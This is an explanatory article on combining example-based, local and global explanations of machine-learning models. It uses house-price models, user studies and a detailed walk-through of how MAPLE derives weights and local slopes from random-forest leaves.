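# Combining example-based, local and global explanations, and using global patterns to find where local explanations fail

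## The three kinds of explanation and the models they describe

An explanation of a machine-learning model is a simplified description of how the model turns inputs into predictions. Models that predict well often combine hundreds of rules or millions of numbers, so nobody can tell by inspecting one why it rejected a loan application or gave a house a certain value. Most explanation methods produce one of three kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation lists past cases that resemble the current case or influenced its prediction. A local explanation gives a simple account of how the model behaves near that case, and a global explanation gives a simple account of how it behaves overall.

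The three kinds of explanation fail in different ways. A local explanation can look sound but miss a sharp change in the model's output for nearby inputs. Knowing the model's overall shape can reveal this failure. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) introduced MAPLE, a model that provides examples and local explanations from a single fit and helps find where the local explanations fail.

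### How a model values a house

The assessor of Cook County, Illinois, has to value every home in the county, sold or not, because property taxes depend on the values. The county had 1.9 million parcels in 2024, according to *Measuring Impact*, a talk by the office's chief data officer (Jardine, 2024). The office describes its model's task as estimating what each home would have sold for last year (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2023).

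The data for such a task are tabular, with a row for each house and a column for each feature, such as living area, lot size, year of construction or neighbourhood. The rows for houses that have sold also include the price, and these rows are the training points. Fitting a model means adjusting it until its outputs come close to the known prices. The fitted model can then predict the price of an unsold house from its features. A lender's model has the same form, with applicants as rows, credit score and loan amount as features, and repayment as the outcome.

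In a tutorial on its method, the Cook County Assessor's Office uses a small model of house sales in Ames, Iowa. House number 2 in the dataset was built in 1997, has 1,629 square feet of living area on a 13,830-square-foot lot, and sold for $189,900.

The simplest model in the tutorial is a decision tree, which makes a prediction through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Each question, called a split, tests one feature. For example, one split in the Ames tree tests whether a house's living area is at most 1,224.5 square feet. The chain ends at a leaf, and all houses in the same leaf get the same prediction, usually the average outcome of the training points there. To grow a tree, the training algorithm searches the features and thresholds for the split that makes the outcomes within the two resulting groups most alike. It then repeats the search inside each group until further splits add little.

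House 2 falls in the same leaf as a house built in 1959 and another built in 2008, so the tree predicts $184,306 for all three. One small tree has too few splits to separate them, which is why practitioners combine many trees, in one of two ways.

A random forest grows each tree on a different random sample of the training points, usually with a random choice of features on offer at each split, and averages the results. With $K$ trees, its prediction at an input $x$ is

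$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar y_k(x),$$

where $\bar y_k(x)$ is the average outcome of the training points that share a leaf with $x$ in tree $k$.

Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and sums their outputs. In the Ames model, the second tree adds $3,322 to the prediction for house 2, for a total of $187,627. It adds $10,207 for the 2008 house and subtracts $1,044 for a house with a slightly smaller living area. The county's real model is also a boosted ensemble, built with Microsoft's LightGBM. It replaced separate linear regressions for each township, and in the office's tests it was consistently more accurate than random forests, shallow neural networks and other alternatives. One downside the office lists is that it is harder to explain than a linear regression.

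Boosted trees no longer hold the top places on tabular benchmarks. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models now do. These are neural networks pretrained on billions of rows that predict on a new table by using its rows as context. The paper cites TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 candidates (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). But it also keeps CatBoost, another boosting system, as a strong baseline that performs very well without tuning, and *TopBench* (2026) notes that no model family wins on every real dataset. Tree models are still a common subject of explanation, and they also help produce explanations because their leaves already sort the training points into groups.

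### Examples: which past sales lie behind the price?

Plumb and colleagues distinguish the kinds of explanation by the question a person asks. If the owner of house 2 wants to know where its prediction came from, an example-based explanation identifies the training points that most closely resemble the house or that influenced its prediction.

The simplest way to find similar houses is nearest neighbours, which lists the closest few by some measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance across all features after rescaling. This distance gives features that have no bearing on price as much weight as those that do. The assessor's tutorial avoids this by counting shared leaves. In a ten-tree version of the Ames model, houses 3 and 62 each share six of ten leaves with house 2. Both date from 1998 and are within 35 square feet of its living area. The 2008 house is also close in living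 area but shares only one leaf, because many of the splits use year of construction. A set of training points chosen by this kind of similarity, which depends on how the output behaves as well as on distance, is called a supervised neighbourhood.

Resemblance and influence can come apart. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought from robust statistics into machine learning, estimate what would change if one training point had been absent. The direct way to find out is to delete the point, refit the model and compare, once for every training point, which is usually far too slow. Koh and Liang instead calculate how the fitted parameters $\hat\theta$ would shift if the training point $z$ counted very slightly more, and from that the effect on the loss $L$ (the measure of error) at a test point:

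$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying the result by $-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training points, estimates the effect of removing $z$. For a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, these estimates showed that one training image of a 7 made the model less confident about another 7. A search for similar images would not have revealed this.

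The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss. Koh and Liang got useful results from some models that break this assumption, but the formula does not carry over directly to trees, whose splits have no gradients. The target itself, the effect of removing one point, is also open to doubt. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that this effect is highly sensitive to randomness in retraining and tends to miss the joint effects of groups of points. If ten near-identical sales support a price, removing any one may change almost nothing.

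### Local explanations: what happens near this house?

The local question is how the prediction changes if the input changes slightly. For house 2 an answer could take the form "near 1,629 square feet, each extra square foot adds so many dollars". Many methods obtain such numbers by weighted linear regression. Ordinary linear regression picks the line (with several features, the flat surface) for which the squared gaps between the line and the data points have the smallest sum. The weighted version multiplies each squared gap by a weight $w_i$ before adding them up:

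$$\min_\beta \sum_i w_i\,(y_i - \beta^{\top}x_i)^2 .$$

The heavily weighted points then determine the line almost entirely. If those points are the ones near house 2, the fitted slopes $\beta$ describe behaviour there, and each slope is a local coefficient.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains individual predictions of any model without looking inside it. It randomly alters the original input to generate artificial ones, runs the explained model on each, and weights them by closeness to the original. It then fits a linear model, limited to a handful of features, to the explained model's predictions. A simple model fitted to another model's predictions is called a surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that faithfulness near one input does not imply faithfulness to the whole model, since a feature that matters a great deal overall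 may not matter locally, and vice versa.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the input's features. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how the expected prediction changes at each step. The order matters when features interact, so SHAP averages these changes over all orders. The credits plus the starting average sum to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way to divide a prediction into a sum of feature credits that has this property, gives absent features no credit, and never lowers a feature's credit when a change to the model raises or preserves that feature's contribution. They also show that a weighted linear regression with a particular choice of weights gives the same credits.

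Jardine presents real SHAP values for a 1915 house of 1,197 square feet. Its size lowers the prediction by $49,459 and its neighbourhood code lowers it by $27,845, while its elementary school district raises it by $26,172. She calls such values confusing on her slide because they "require understanding the 'baseline'", and the Cook County Assessor's Office later built its comparable-sales tool. The office announced in *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025) that homeowners can now look up the five most significant sales behind their valuation.

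In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its slope times the difference between its value and its average, though it is easy to misread as the slope itself. Suppose a model adds $100 per square foot and the average living area is 1,500 square feet. House 2, at 1,629 square feet, gets a SHAP value of $12,900 for its size. A house of exactly 1,500 square feet gets zero, though an extra square foot would add $100 to the predicted price of either house. This may be why SHAP is hard to fit into formal definitions of a local explanation. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) define one as a region around the input together with a simple function that approximates the model there. They concede that SHAP does not fit this definition, because it is unclear what its region and function would be.

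Anchors fit that definition well. An anchor is an if-then rule that applies to the input, and as long as the rule holds, changes to the other features almost never alter the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) requires 95 per cent precision, meaning that at least 95 per cent of sampled inputs that satisfy the rule receive the same prediction. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the search looks for the one with the widest coverage, the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. For an ensemble of 400 boosted trees trained on Lending Club loans, one anchor is that a FICO credit score of 649 or less gives "bad loan". Another is that a score between 649 and 699, with a loan between $5,400 and $10,000, gives "good loan".

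Papers disagree about whether anchors are local or global explanations. Plumb and colleagues call them global, a category they define as rules that generally hold for all inputs or for a well-defined subset. Ribeiro and colleagues had placed anchors among local methods, and later work mostly agrees. The survey by Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, lists them as local. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an anchor on continuous data as a box around the input with one constant prediction inside, and Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, analyse anchors alongside SHAP and gradients. The local label seems right, because the search starts from one input and the rule covers a region around it. That region can be large, though. For boosted trees, an average anchor covered 28.4 per cent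 of the test cases in the lending data but only 4.8 per cent in data on released prisoners. Unlike a LIME slope, a rule also has an explicit boundary, so its reader knows which other cases it covers.

### Global explanations: what does the model do in general?

A global explanation describes the patterns underlying a model's behaviour. One form is a rule list, an ordered series of if-then statements in which the first matching condition determines the output. A short rule list can be the predictive model itself, in which case the list is a complete explanation, or it can be a surrogate for a more complicated model. Ribeiro and colleagues point out in their work on anchors that a simple surrogate cannot capture everything a complex model does, and that its reader cannot tell where it is faithful.

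A feature-importance ranking gives less information. One common method shuffles a single column at random, so that each house receives some other house's living area, and measures how much accuracy the model loses. Another adds up, over all the trees, how much the splits on a feature reduced the spread of outcomes. Either way, the owner of house 2 learns how much living area matters to the model's prices in general, but not whether it raised or lowered the model's price for house 2, or by how much.

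### Why slopes suit smooth change and rules suit jumps

Whether a slope or a rule describes a model better depends on the shape of the model's response. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with three functions of a single feature: a straight line, a steep S-curve and a step.

In the linear model, the predicted price rises by $100 for every square foot of living area between 1,000 and 2,000. A single slope, the same for every house, describes this completely. Rules describe it poorly because they have to divide the range into bins. Ten rules, each covering 100 square feet and predicting the price at the middle of its bin, are wrong by up to $5,000 at the edges, and halving that error takes twice as many rules. The rules also suggest jumps that the model does not have.

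Suppose a town permits a second dwelling on any lot of 10,000 square feet or more, and the predicted price steps up by $50,000 at that size and is flat on both sides. A single rule captures this exactly. The slope is zero at both 9,900 and 10,100 square feet, so an explanation based only on the immediate surroundings of either lot gives lot size no effect. Widening the neighbourhood until it spans the jump produces a different error. For a lot right at the threshold, a line fitted to points spread evenly over 1,000 square feet on each side has a slope of $37.50 per square foot. With 500 square feet on each side, the slope doubles to $75. Neither is the model's slope at any lot size. At the ends of either neighbourhood, the fitted line is also $12,500 below the lower price level and $12,500 above the higher one.

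The S-curve is the treacherous case, since it is smooth and a slope exists at every point. Let the same $50,000 rise follow the curve

$$p(s) = \frac{50{,}000}{1+e^{-0.05\,(s-10{,}000)}},$$

where $s$ is the lot size and $p(s)$ the amount added to the price. At 10,000 square feet the slope is $625 per square foot. At 9,800 it is about 11 cents. Both numbers are correct where they stand, but the owner of the 9,800-square-foot lot who relied on the 11 cents would expect another 400 square feet to add about $45, and the model would add nearly $50,000. A rule with its threshold at 10,000 is off by much only within a narrow band around that size.

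Plumb and colleagues call such jumps and very steep changes global patterns, because they are hard to detect or model with local explanations. They argue that most real datasets contain both smooth effects and global patterns, so neither slopes nor rules are enough alone.

For tree ensembles, the distinction is blurred. Each tree returns one number per leaf, so the prediction of a forest or a boosted model is a step function, with many small steps where the underlying trend is smooth and a few large ones where it jumps. Adding one square foot to house 2 changes its predicted price only if the house crosses a split. The exact slope is zero at almost every input, so a useful local coefficient has to come from a neighbourhood of some width. As with the lot at the threshold, the choice of width can change the coefficient.

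## Why the explanations are usually produced separately, and whether to combine them

The owner of house 2 might want a list of similar sales, a price per square foot and the model's general rules. Each would normally come from a different method, with its own way of choosing which houses to use. The methods are separate partly for technical reasons and partly because of how the research happened to develop.

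### Different objects, access, users and literatures

Examples are data points, while local and global explanations describe the effects of features, and converting one kind into another takes further work. Getting a slope from a list of ten sales requires fitting a line to them, and the slope at one house does not show where the price of another house jumps.

The methods also need different access to the model. LIME and anchors only need to run it on chosen inputs, so an outside auditor could apply them to a lender's system without seeing how it works. Influence functions need the training data, the fitted parameters and the derivatives of the loss. Counting shared leaves requires the trees and the training points. An auditor without access to other applicants' records therefore cannot use examples.

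Users also differ in the explanations they need. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that almost all studies of explanations include a local one, because users need it to accept or reject a recommendation. Subject-matter experts, such as doctors, can often judge a case from the raw data, and they rely less on local explanations and more on global ones. AI specialists ask about the model's training and test performance.

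The research communities have divided along similar lines. Methods that score features came from explainable AI, and methods that score training points came from data-centric AI (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). User studies rarely combine the two kinds of explanation. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counted 58 studies that showed people feature importance, and 36 of them showed no other type of explanation. Only 14 studies used examples, and nine used both local and global explanations.

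Dashboards such as the What-If Tool and Explainer Dashboard partly combine the methods by showing several on one screen. But *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) points out that users then have to work out which panel suits their question, which is hard without training in machine learning.

### What a combination could add

Separate methods rely on separate approximations, which can conflict even when the model's behaviour is simple. In the earlier example, the predicted price steps up by $50,000 at a lot size of 10,000 square feet. For a lot of 9,900 square feet, a line fitted to points spread evenly over 1,000 square feet on each side has a slope of about $37 per square foot. A forest trained on the same sales would probably split near 10,000, so the sales that share most leaves with this lot would nearly all be smaller than 10,000 square feet, and their prices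 would not depend on lot size. The owner would see a sizeable effect of lot size in one explanation and none in the other because the methods used different neighbourhoods, but neither explanation would show this. Even two feature-based methods can disagree about the same prediction.

This conflict cannot arise if the same weights select the sales and fit the line, as in MAPLE, because the slope then summarises the listed sales. Both outputs can still be wrong, though. In the example, the slope would be close to zero and the sales would be consistent with it, so the owner would have no warning that another 100 square feet adds $50,000.

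A global rule would supply that warning. The better argument for combining explanations is that each kind can reveal something another misses. A list of sales can show that a price depends on a few houses in another part of town, or on a sale someone recorded wrongly, which neither a slope nor a rule would show. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, feature scores may suggest that a neural network does not rely on sensitive features, while an analysis of its internal parts uncovers neurons that encode biased patterns.

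### How much follows from shared techniques?

Zhang and colleagues also compare methods that attribute a prediction to input features, to training points, or to components of the model such as neurons and layers. They argue that all three kinds use the same few techniques.

| Technique | Input features | Training points | Model components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Cover part of an image and rerun the model | Delete a point and retrain | Disturb a neuron's activity and rerun the model |
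| Gradients | Differentiate the output with respect to each feature | Calculate influence functions | Estimate from gradients the effect of changing an activation |
| Linear approximation | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The parallel is closest in the bottom row. In the form Zhang and colleagues describe, LIME switches features on and off and fits

$$f(x_z) \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the altered input $x_z$ keeps feature $j$ and 0 if not. Datamodels switch training points on and off instead:

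$$f_S(x) \approx c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i s_i,$$

where $f_S$ is the model trained on the subset $S$, and $s_i$ is 1 if $S$ contains training point $i$. In both cases the fitted coefficients are the explanation. COAR does the same with model components.

This resemblance has helped researchers extend Shapley values, the scheme for dividing credit that underlies SHAP, from features to training points and neurons. They have also extended the practice of averaging over random variations to make scores more stable. The three kinds of method also share problems, including heavy computation and results that change with the random seed.

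Two explanation methods can use the same mathematics without having any calculations to share, even when they are applied to the same prediction. Each data point for LIME's regression requires one run of the model, while each data point for a datamodel requires a new training run. The two regressions use different data, and the coefficients $w$ do not constrain the coefficients $v$.

Feature-based methods are more closely unified. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Han and others showing that eight of them, including LIME and a version of SHAP, all approximate the model near an input with a simple function. The methods differ in how they define the neighbourhood and measure error. Zhang and colleagues only hypothesise that a similar account holds for methods based on training points and components. They leave to future research how to use the different types together and when they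 will support or contradict one another. Their scheme does not distinguish local from global explanations, so it covers only part of what MAPLE tries to combine.

They consider the objection that the fields have benefited from growing separately. For instance, scores for training points are easier to compare with other ways of selecting data when both belong to one literature. They reply that the connections between the fields suggest new research. That is a good reason for the communities to read each other's papers, but a weak reason to show users all their outputs together. The case for combining outputs is stronger for MAPLE, because its examples and slopes share a set of weights as well as a technique.

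### The case against combining

Different kinds of explanation can conflict even when all of them are correct. A feature can matter overall but have little effect on a particular prediction, and a sale similar to the one being explained may have had little influence on the model's prediction. A reader who expects the explanations to match may conclude that one is wrong, or believe whichever is easiest to follow.

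In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants using a dashboard with several explanations often settled on one they found intuitive and used it for questions it could not answer. They then treated the other explanations as confirmation, or disregarded any that did not fit. One participant looked at a curve showing how the prediction for a single case varied with the number of loans. The case sat at the peak, so the participant decided that the number of loans had a positive effect. A second explanation listed the smallest changes that would alter the prediction. The number of loans was not on the list, and the participant took this as further support. But a feature can be missing from such a list because changing other features was enough to alter the prediction.

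More explanations also take longer to read. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which larger explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

The last objection is that explanations from a single fit can all share its mistakes. Suppose someone trains a forest to imitate the assessor's model, and the forest never splits on lot size even though the assessor's model uses it. The forest's lists of similar houses will ignore lot size, its importance ranking will put lot size at zero, and a local model that uses only the top-ranked features will omit it. The three explanations will agree but be wrong about the assessor's model. Separate methods are less likely to make the same mistake, so agreement between them is at least weak evidence that they are right. Using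 a single fit rules out contradictions between the explanations, but their agreement is then no evidence that they are right.

### What happened when people used combined explanations

Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, recruited 50 people online and analysed the answers of 49. Participants read explanations of decision trees that predicted coronary heart disease. The local version gave only the rule that applied to the patient. For example, a patient called Mr Bender was at high risk because his body mass index was not healthy and he drank more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day. The version the researchers called global listed every rule for high risk and then named the one Mr Bender met. This version included the local explanation, so the experiment in effect compared a local explanation with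 a combined one.

Most participants liked the longer version. A cluster analysis put 38 of the 49 in two groups that rated it more understandable, although average ratings across all participants barely differed. They also made more mistakes with it. After reading each explanation, participants marked the features that mattered, and the researchers calculated

$$D = \frac{d(V, C)}{N},$$

where $V$ is the participant's set of features, $C$ the correct set, $d$ the number of features on which they differ, and $N$ the total number of features. The average error was 0.07 for local explanations of small trees and 0.19 for the longer ones. With larger trees it was 0.13 and 0.30.

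The scoring may account for part of this gap. The correct features for a local explanation were those on the patient's path through the tree, while for the longer version they were all the features in the tree. A participant who read all the rules and marked only the features that decided Mr Bender's case would have lost points for a sensible answer. The two versions also described different trees. The finding that people can like an explanation without understanding it better is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap.

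In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) came to a similar conclusion with a more direct test. They asked 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and collected 2,166 responses. One condition combined LIME, an anchor, a similar case and a small change that would flip the prediction. On a table of personal incomes, LIME alone improved the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.83, while the combination improved it by 0.33 points, with a margin of 10.30. On film reviews, the combination had the largest average gain, 3.80 points, but the margin was 11.09. These margins are too wide to establish that the added explanations made LIME less useful. The students nevertheless rated the combination among the best explanations, and their ratings did not predict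 whether they would answer correctly.

Combining explanations can have mixed effects on decisions. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with a suggestion from an AI system that was right in 7 of 12 cases. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw highlighted pixels, two similar training images, or both.

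| Explanation | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer | Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar images | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Combined | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw similar images, with or without highlights, were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Adding highlights to the images made no reliable difference. Casolin and colleagues suspect information overload, but they had also chosen highlights and images that carried roughly the same information, so combining them added little. The result is therefore stronger evidence against combining redundant explanations than against combining complementary ones.

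Combining explanations has succeeded most clearly in a different task, improving a model. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers 15 minutes to improve a random forest that predicted diabetes, by selecting features and correcting or filtering the training data. One group saw a summary of the training data and its defects, another saw global feature importance and decision rules, and a third saw everything. In the third group, 88.8 per cent raised the model's accuracy, against 59 and 40 per cent in the other two. They also reported a heavier workload, and they neither understood the system better nor trusted it more. However, the researchers excluded 22 people who had left questions or tasks unfinished, and the combined group was the smallest, with 18 members. If the fuller dashboard led less committed participants to give up, excluding them would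 have raised that group's success rate.

Ziadeh and Knoche found similar conflicts in the wider literature. Adding global explanations to local ones improved understanding and reduced excessive trust in some studies, but only added work in others. They noticed that the studies that found a benefit used tabular data, where the link between a case and its prediction is hard to see, while the others used text or images that people could check for themselves. This pattern fits the bird and diabetes experiments but not Hase and Bansal's income data, and it is based on only a handful of studies. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey ran tests with the experts the system was meant for.

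Recent experiments have studied how to present several explanations to people. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard with a conversational assistant. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. The researchers suggest that explanations led users to overestimate how well they understood the system. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) notes that combined explanations have helped experts in healthcare but that researchers have hardly studied them with lay users.

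### When combining is worth the cost

Combining explanations is most likely to be worth the effort for people who build or audit a model, because they usually have time to compare explanations, and a disagreement can help them find a fault. The computation required also depends on the model. Finding similar cases with a forest of decision trees takes almost no extra computation, while a method that needs thousands of retrained models may take more than the explanation is worth.

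Someone who wants to understand a single decision is probably better off with one explanation that fits the question. The other kinds can still help whoever prepares that explanation. For example, before showing a homeowner a slope, an assessor's office could check it against the jumps in the model's global explanation, and show a rule instead where the slope would mislead. If all the explanations come from one model fitted to another model's predictions, the office also has to measure how closely the fitted model follows the original, because the explanations can agree with each other even when the fit is poor.

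## Fitting MAPLE: one model for examples, local slopes and feature selection

MAPLE combines two earlier methods based on decision trees. *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression* (Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2016) introduced SILO, which uses a forest to decide which training points count as neighbours of an input and then fits a linear model to them. *Variable Importance Using Decision Trees* (Kazemitabar, Amini and colleagues, 2017) introduced DStump, which ranks features by how well a single split on each one separates the outcomes. MAPLE fits SILO's linear models using only the features that a version of DStump ranks highest.

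### Weights from shared leaves

The procedure starts with an ordinary random forest of $K$ trees. For an input $x$, MAPLE finds the leaf that $x$ reaches in each tree and gives weight to the training points in it. Let $T_i(x)$ be the set of trees in which training point $x_i$ shares a leaf with $x$, and let $n_k(x)$ be the number of training points in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$. The weight of $x_i$ is

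$$w_i(x) = \sum_{k\in T_i(x)}\frac{1}{K\,n_k(x)}.$$

Each tree divides one unit of weight equally among the points in the leaf, and the formula averages these weights over the trees. Sharing a leaf of three points therefore counts for more than sharing a leaf of thirty, whereas the two count equally in the Ames example, which uses a plain count of shared leaves.

An example with one feature, two trees and six training points shows the arithmetic. The outcome jumps from 0 to 1 between feature values of 0.45 and 0.55. The first tree splits at 0.5, and the second splits at both 0.5 and 0.2. The split at 0.2 doesn't improve accuracy, since the outcomes on both sides of it are 0, but it makes the weights unequal.

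| Training point $x_i$ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome $y_i$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree one's share at $x = 0.48$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree two's share at $x = 0.48$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight at $x = 0.48$ | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight at $x = 0.52$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution over the training points, which Plumb and colleagues call the local training distribution. In *Forest Guided Smoothing*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) describe the same weights as a kernel whose shape adapts to the data. A kernel is a function that sets how quickly influence fades with distance. The neighbourhood is narrow along features that the trees split often and wide along those they ignore. This appealed to Bloniarz and colleagues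 because methods that weight points by straight-line distance may do badly when there are many features.

A forest's own prediction is a weighted average that uses these weights. Substituting the leaf averages into the formula for a random forest and collecting the terms for each training point gives

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i .$$

In the example, the forest predicts 0 at 0.48 and 1 at 0.52.

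### Lines instead of averages

An average is a poor prediction for an input at the edge of its neighbourhood. Suppose three sold houses of 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700 square feet have equal weight, and prices rise by $100 per square foot. Their average price is $10,000 too low for a 1,700-square-foot house, but a line fitted to the three sales gives the correct price.

SILO therefore keeps the forest's weights and replaces the average with a weighted linear regression. In the notation of Künzel, Saarinen and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators*, slightly adapted, it solves

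$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,\bigl(y_i - a - b^{\top}(x_i - x)\bigr)^2 .$$

The regression uses each feature's difference from its value at the input $x$, so the intercept $a$ is the prediction at $x$ and the entries of $b$ are the local coefficients.

At 0.48 in the six-point example, all the training points with any weight have outcome 0, so the line is flat at 0. At 0.52, the points with weight all have outcome 1, so the line is flat at 1. Both lines fit their neighbourhoods perfectly, but a move of 0.04 changes the prediction from 0 to 1.

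The slopes are zero because both trees split exactly at the jump, but trees in a real forest don't all split there. Most forests grow each tree on a bootstrap sample, which draws training points at random with replacement, so a tree may use one point twice and another not at all. Suppose a third tree's sample misses only the point at 0.55. That tree would split halfway between 0.45 and 0.7, at 0.575. The point at 0.55 would then fall in the same leaf as the input 0.48, although the tree wasn't trained on it. With all three trees, the weights at 0.48 are 7/36, 13/36, 13/36, 3/36, 0 and 0, and the slope rises from 0 to 0.90. Six random draws from six points miss any given point about a third of the time, so such a gap is not unusual.

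The forest itself would still predict 0 at 0.48, because every point that the third tree did use in that leaf has outcome 0. The simple weights no longer match the forest. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) corrects this with weights that take account of the draws:

$$w_i(x) = \sum_{k\in T_i(x)}\frac{m_{ik}}{K\,M_k(x)},$$

where $m_{ik}$ is the number of times the sample for tree $k$ includes point $i$, and $M_k(x)$ is the total number of draws in the leaf. The paper proves that these weights reproduce the forest's predictions exactly for training points, if one uses only the trees that did not train on the point in question. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) applies them to new inputs as well. In the example, they give the point at 0.55 no weight at 0.48, and the slope returns to 0. Whether that is an improvement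 depends on the purpose. A slope of 0.90 is wrong for a function that is flat on both sides of the jump, but it would at least have shown that the feature matters.

Other methods have changed the trees as well as the weights. Künzel and colleagues describe local linear forests, which choose splits using a linear model's residuals and penalise large coefficients. Their own method fits a penalised regression in every leaf and chooses the splits that best suit those regressions. MAPLE keeps SILO's simpler design, so it works with any standard forest.

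### Which features get a slope

A local regression needs enough neighbours to determine its coefficients. The usage example in Bloniarz's *SILO* code grows 100 trees with at most ten training points in a leaf, so an input may have only a few dozen neighbours with much weight. A few dozen neighbours cannot determine the 102 slopes that a dataset with 102 features would require, and an explanation with that many slopes would be of little use. MAPLE therefore ranks the features and drops the weaker ones before it fits the local regression.

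DStump ranks features using a stump, which is a tree with one split. For each feature, it sorts the training points by that feature, splits the list in the middle, and calculates the variance of the outcomes in the lower half. If the feature is relevant, points with similar values tend to have similar outcomes, so the variance is low. In the six-point example, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 across all the points and zero within each half.

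MAPLE takes its scores from the forest it has already grown. If the first split of tree $k$, at the root, reduces the variance of the outcomes by $r_k$, the score of feature $j$ is

$$s_j = \sum_{k\,:\,\text{root of tree } k \text{ splits on } j} r_k .$$

This works only because the features available at each split are chosen at random. If all features were available at every root, the strongest one would be used for nearly every root split, and most of the others would score zero.

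MAPLE then has to decide how many features to keep. It fits its local regressions with the top feature, then with the top two, and so on, and measures the error each time on validation data that it did not use for fitting. The number with the lowest error becomes $d$. With $z_i$ for training point $i$ reduced to those $d$ features plus a constant, the final model is

$$\hat\beta_x = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,(y_i - \beta^{\top}z_i)^2, \qquad \hat f_{\text{MAPLE}}(x) = \hat\beta_x^{\top} z,$$

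where $z$ is the input reduced in the same way. The weights still depend on every feature that the trees split on. Only the slopes are limited to the chosen $d$, and the choice is the same for every input. A swimming pool that affects prices in one expensive suburb and nowhere else may therefore get no slope even in that suburb.

Kazemitabar and colleagues prove that DStump finds the right features under certain conditions. Suppose that $s$ out of $p$ features matter, that they contribute about equally to a linear model, and that the features are independent and uniformly distributed. DStump then needs on the order of $s^2\log(p-s)$ training points. The best possible method needs about $s\log(p-s)$. The Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many slopes to zero, achieves this. DStump is simpler but needs more data. It also works for some curved relationships. The proof covers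 additive models, in which each feature makes a separate contribution, if the contributions meet some further conditions. Convex rising curves and concave falling curves meet the strictest of these conditions.

The proof does not apply directly to MAPLE because it assumes splits at the median, while the root of each tree in a forest is split where this reduces variance most. *Optimal Sparse Recovery with Decision Stumps* (2023) narrows the gap by analysing both kinds of split, but it still allows a threshold to be fitted on every feature, whereas each root in MAPLE is split using only a random subset of features.

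Interactions are a more serious problem. A reviewer for NIPS, which published the DStump paper, pointed out that the method cannot handle them efficiently because it considers features one by one. When Kazemitabar and colleagues added interactions to simulations with 200 features and 1,024 training points, DStump recovered fewer of the relevant features than a score that summed the variance reductions over every split in the tree.

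The extreme case is a pure interaction, in which neither feature has any effect on average. Suppose a house sells for $10,000 above the average if it is in the suburbs with a garage or in the centre without one, and $10,000 below the average otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, houses with and without garages have the same average price, and so do suburban and central houses. A root split on either feature then removes no variance, so both features score zero, although together they determine the price completely.

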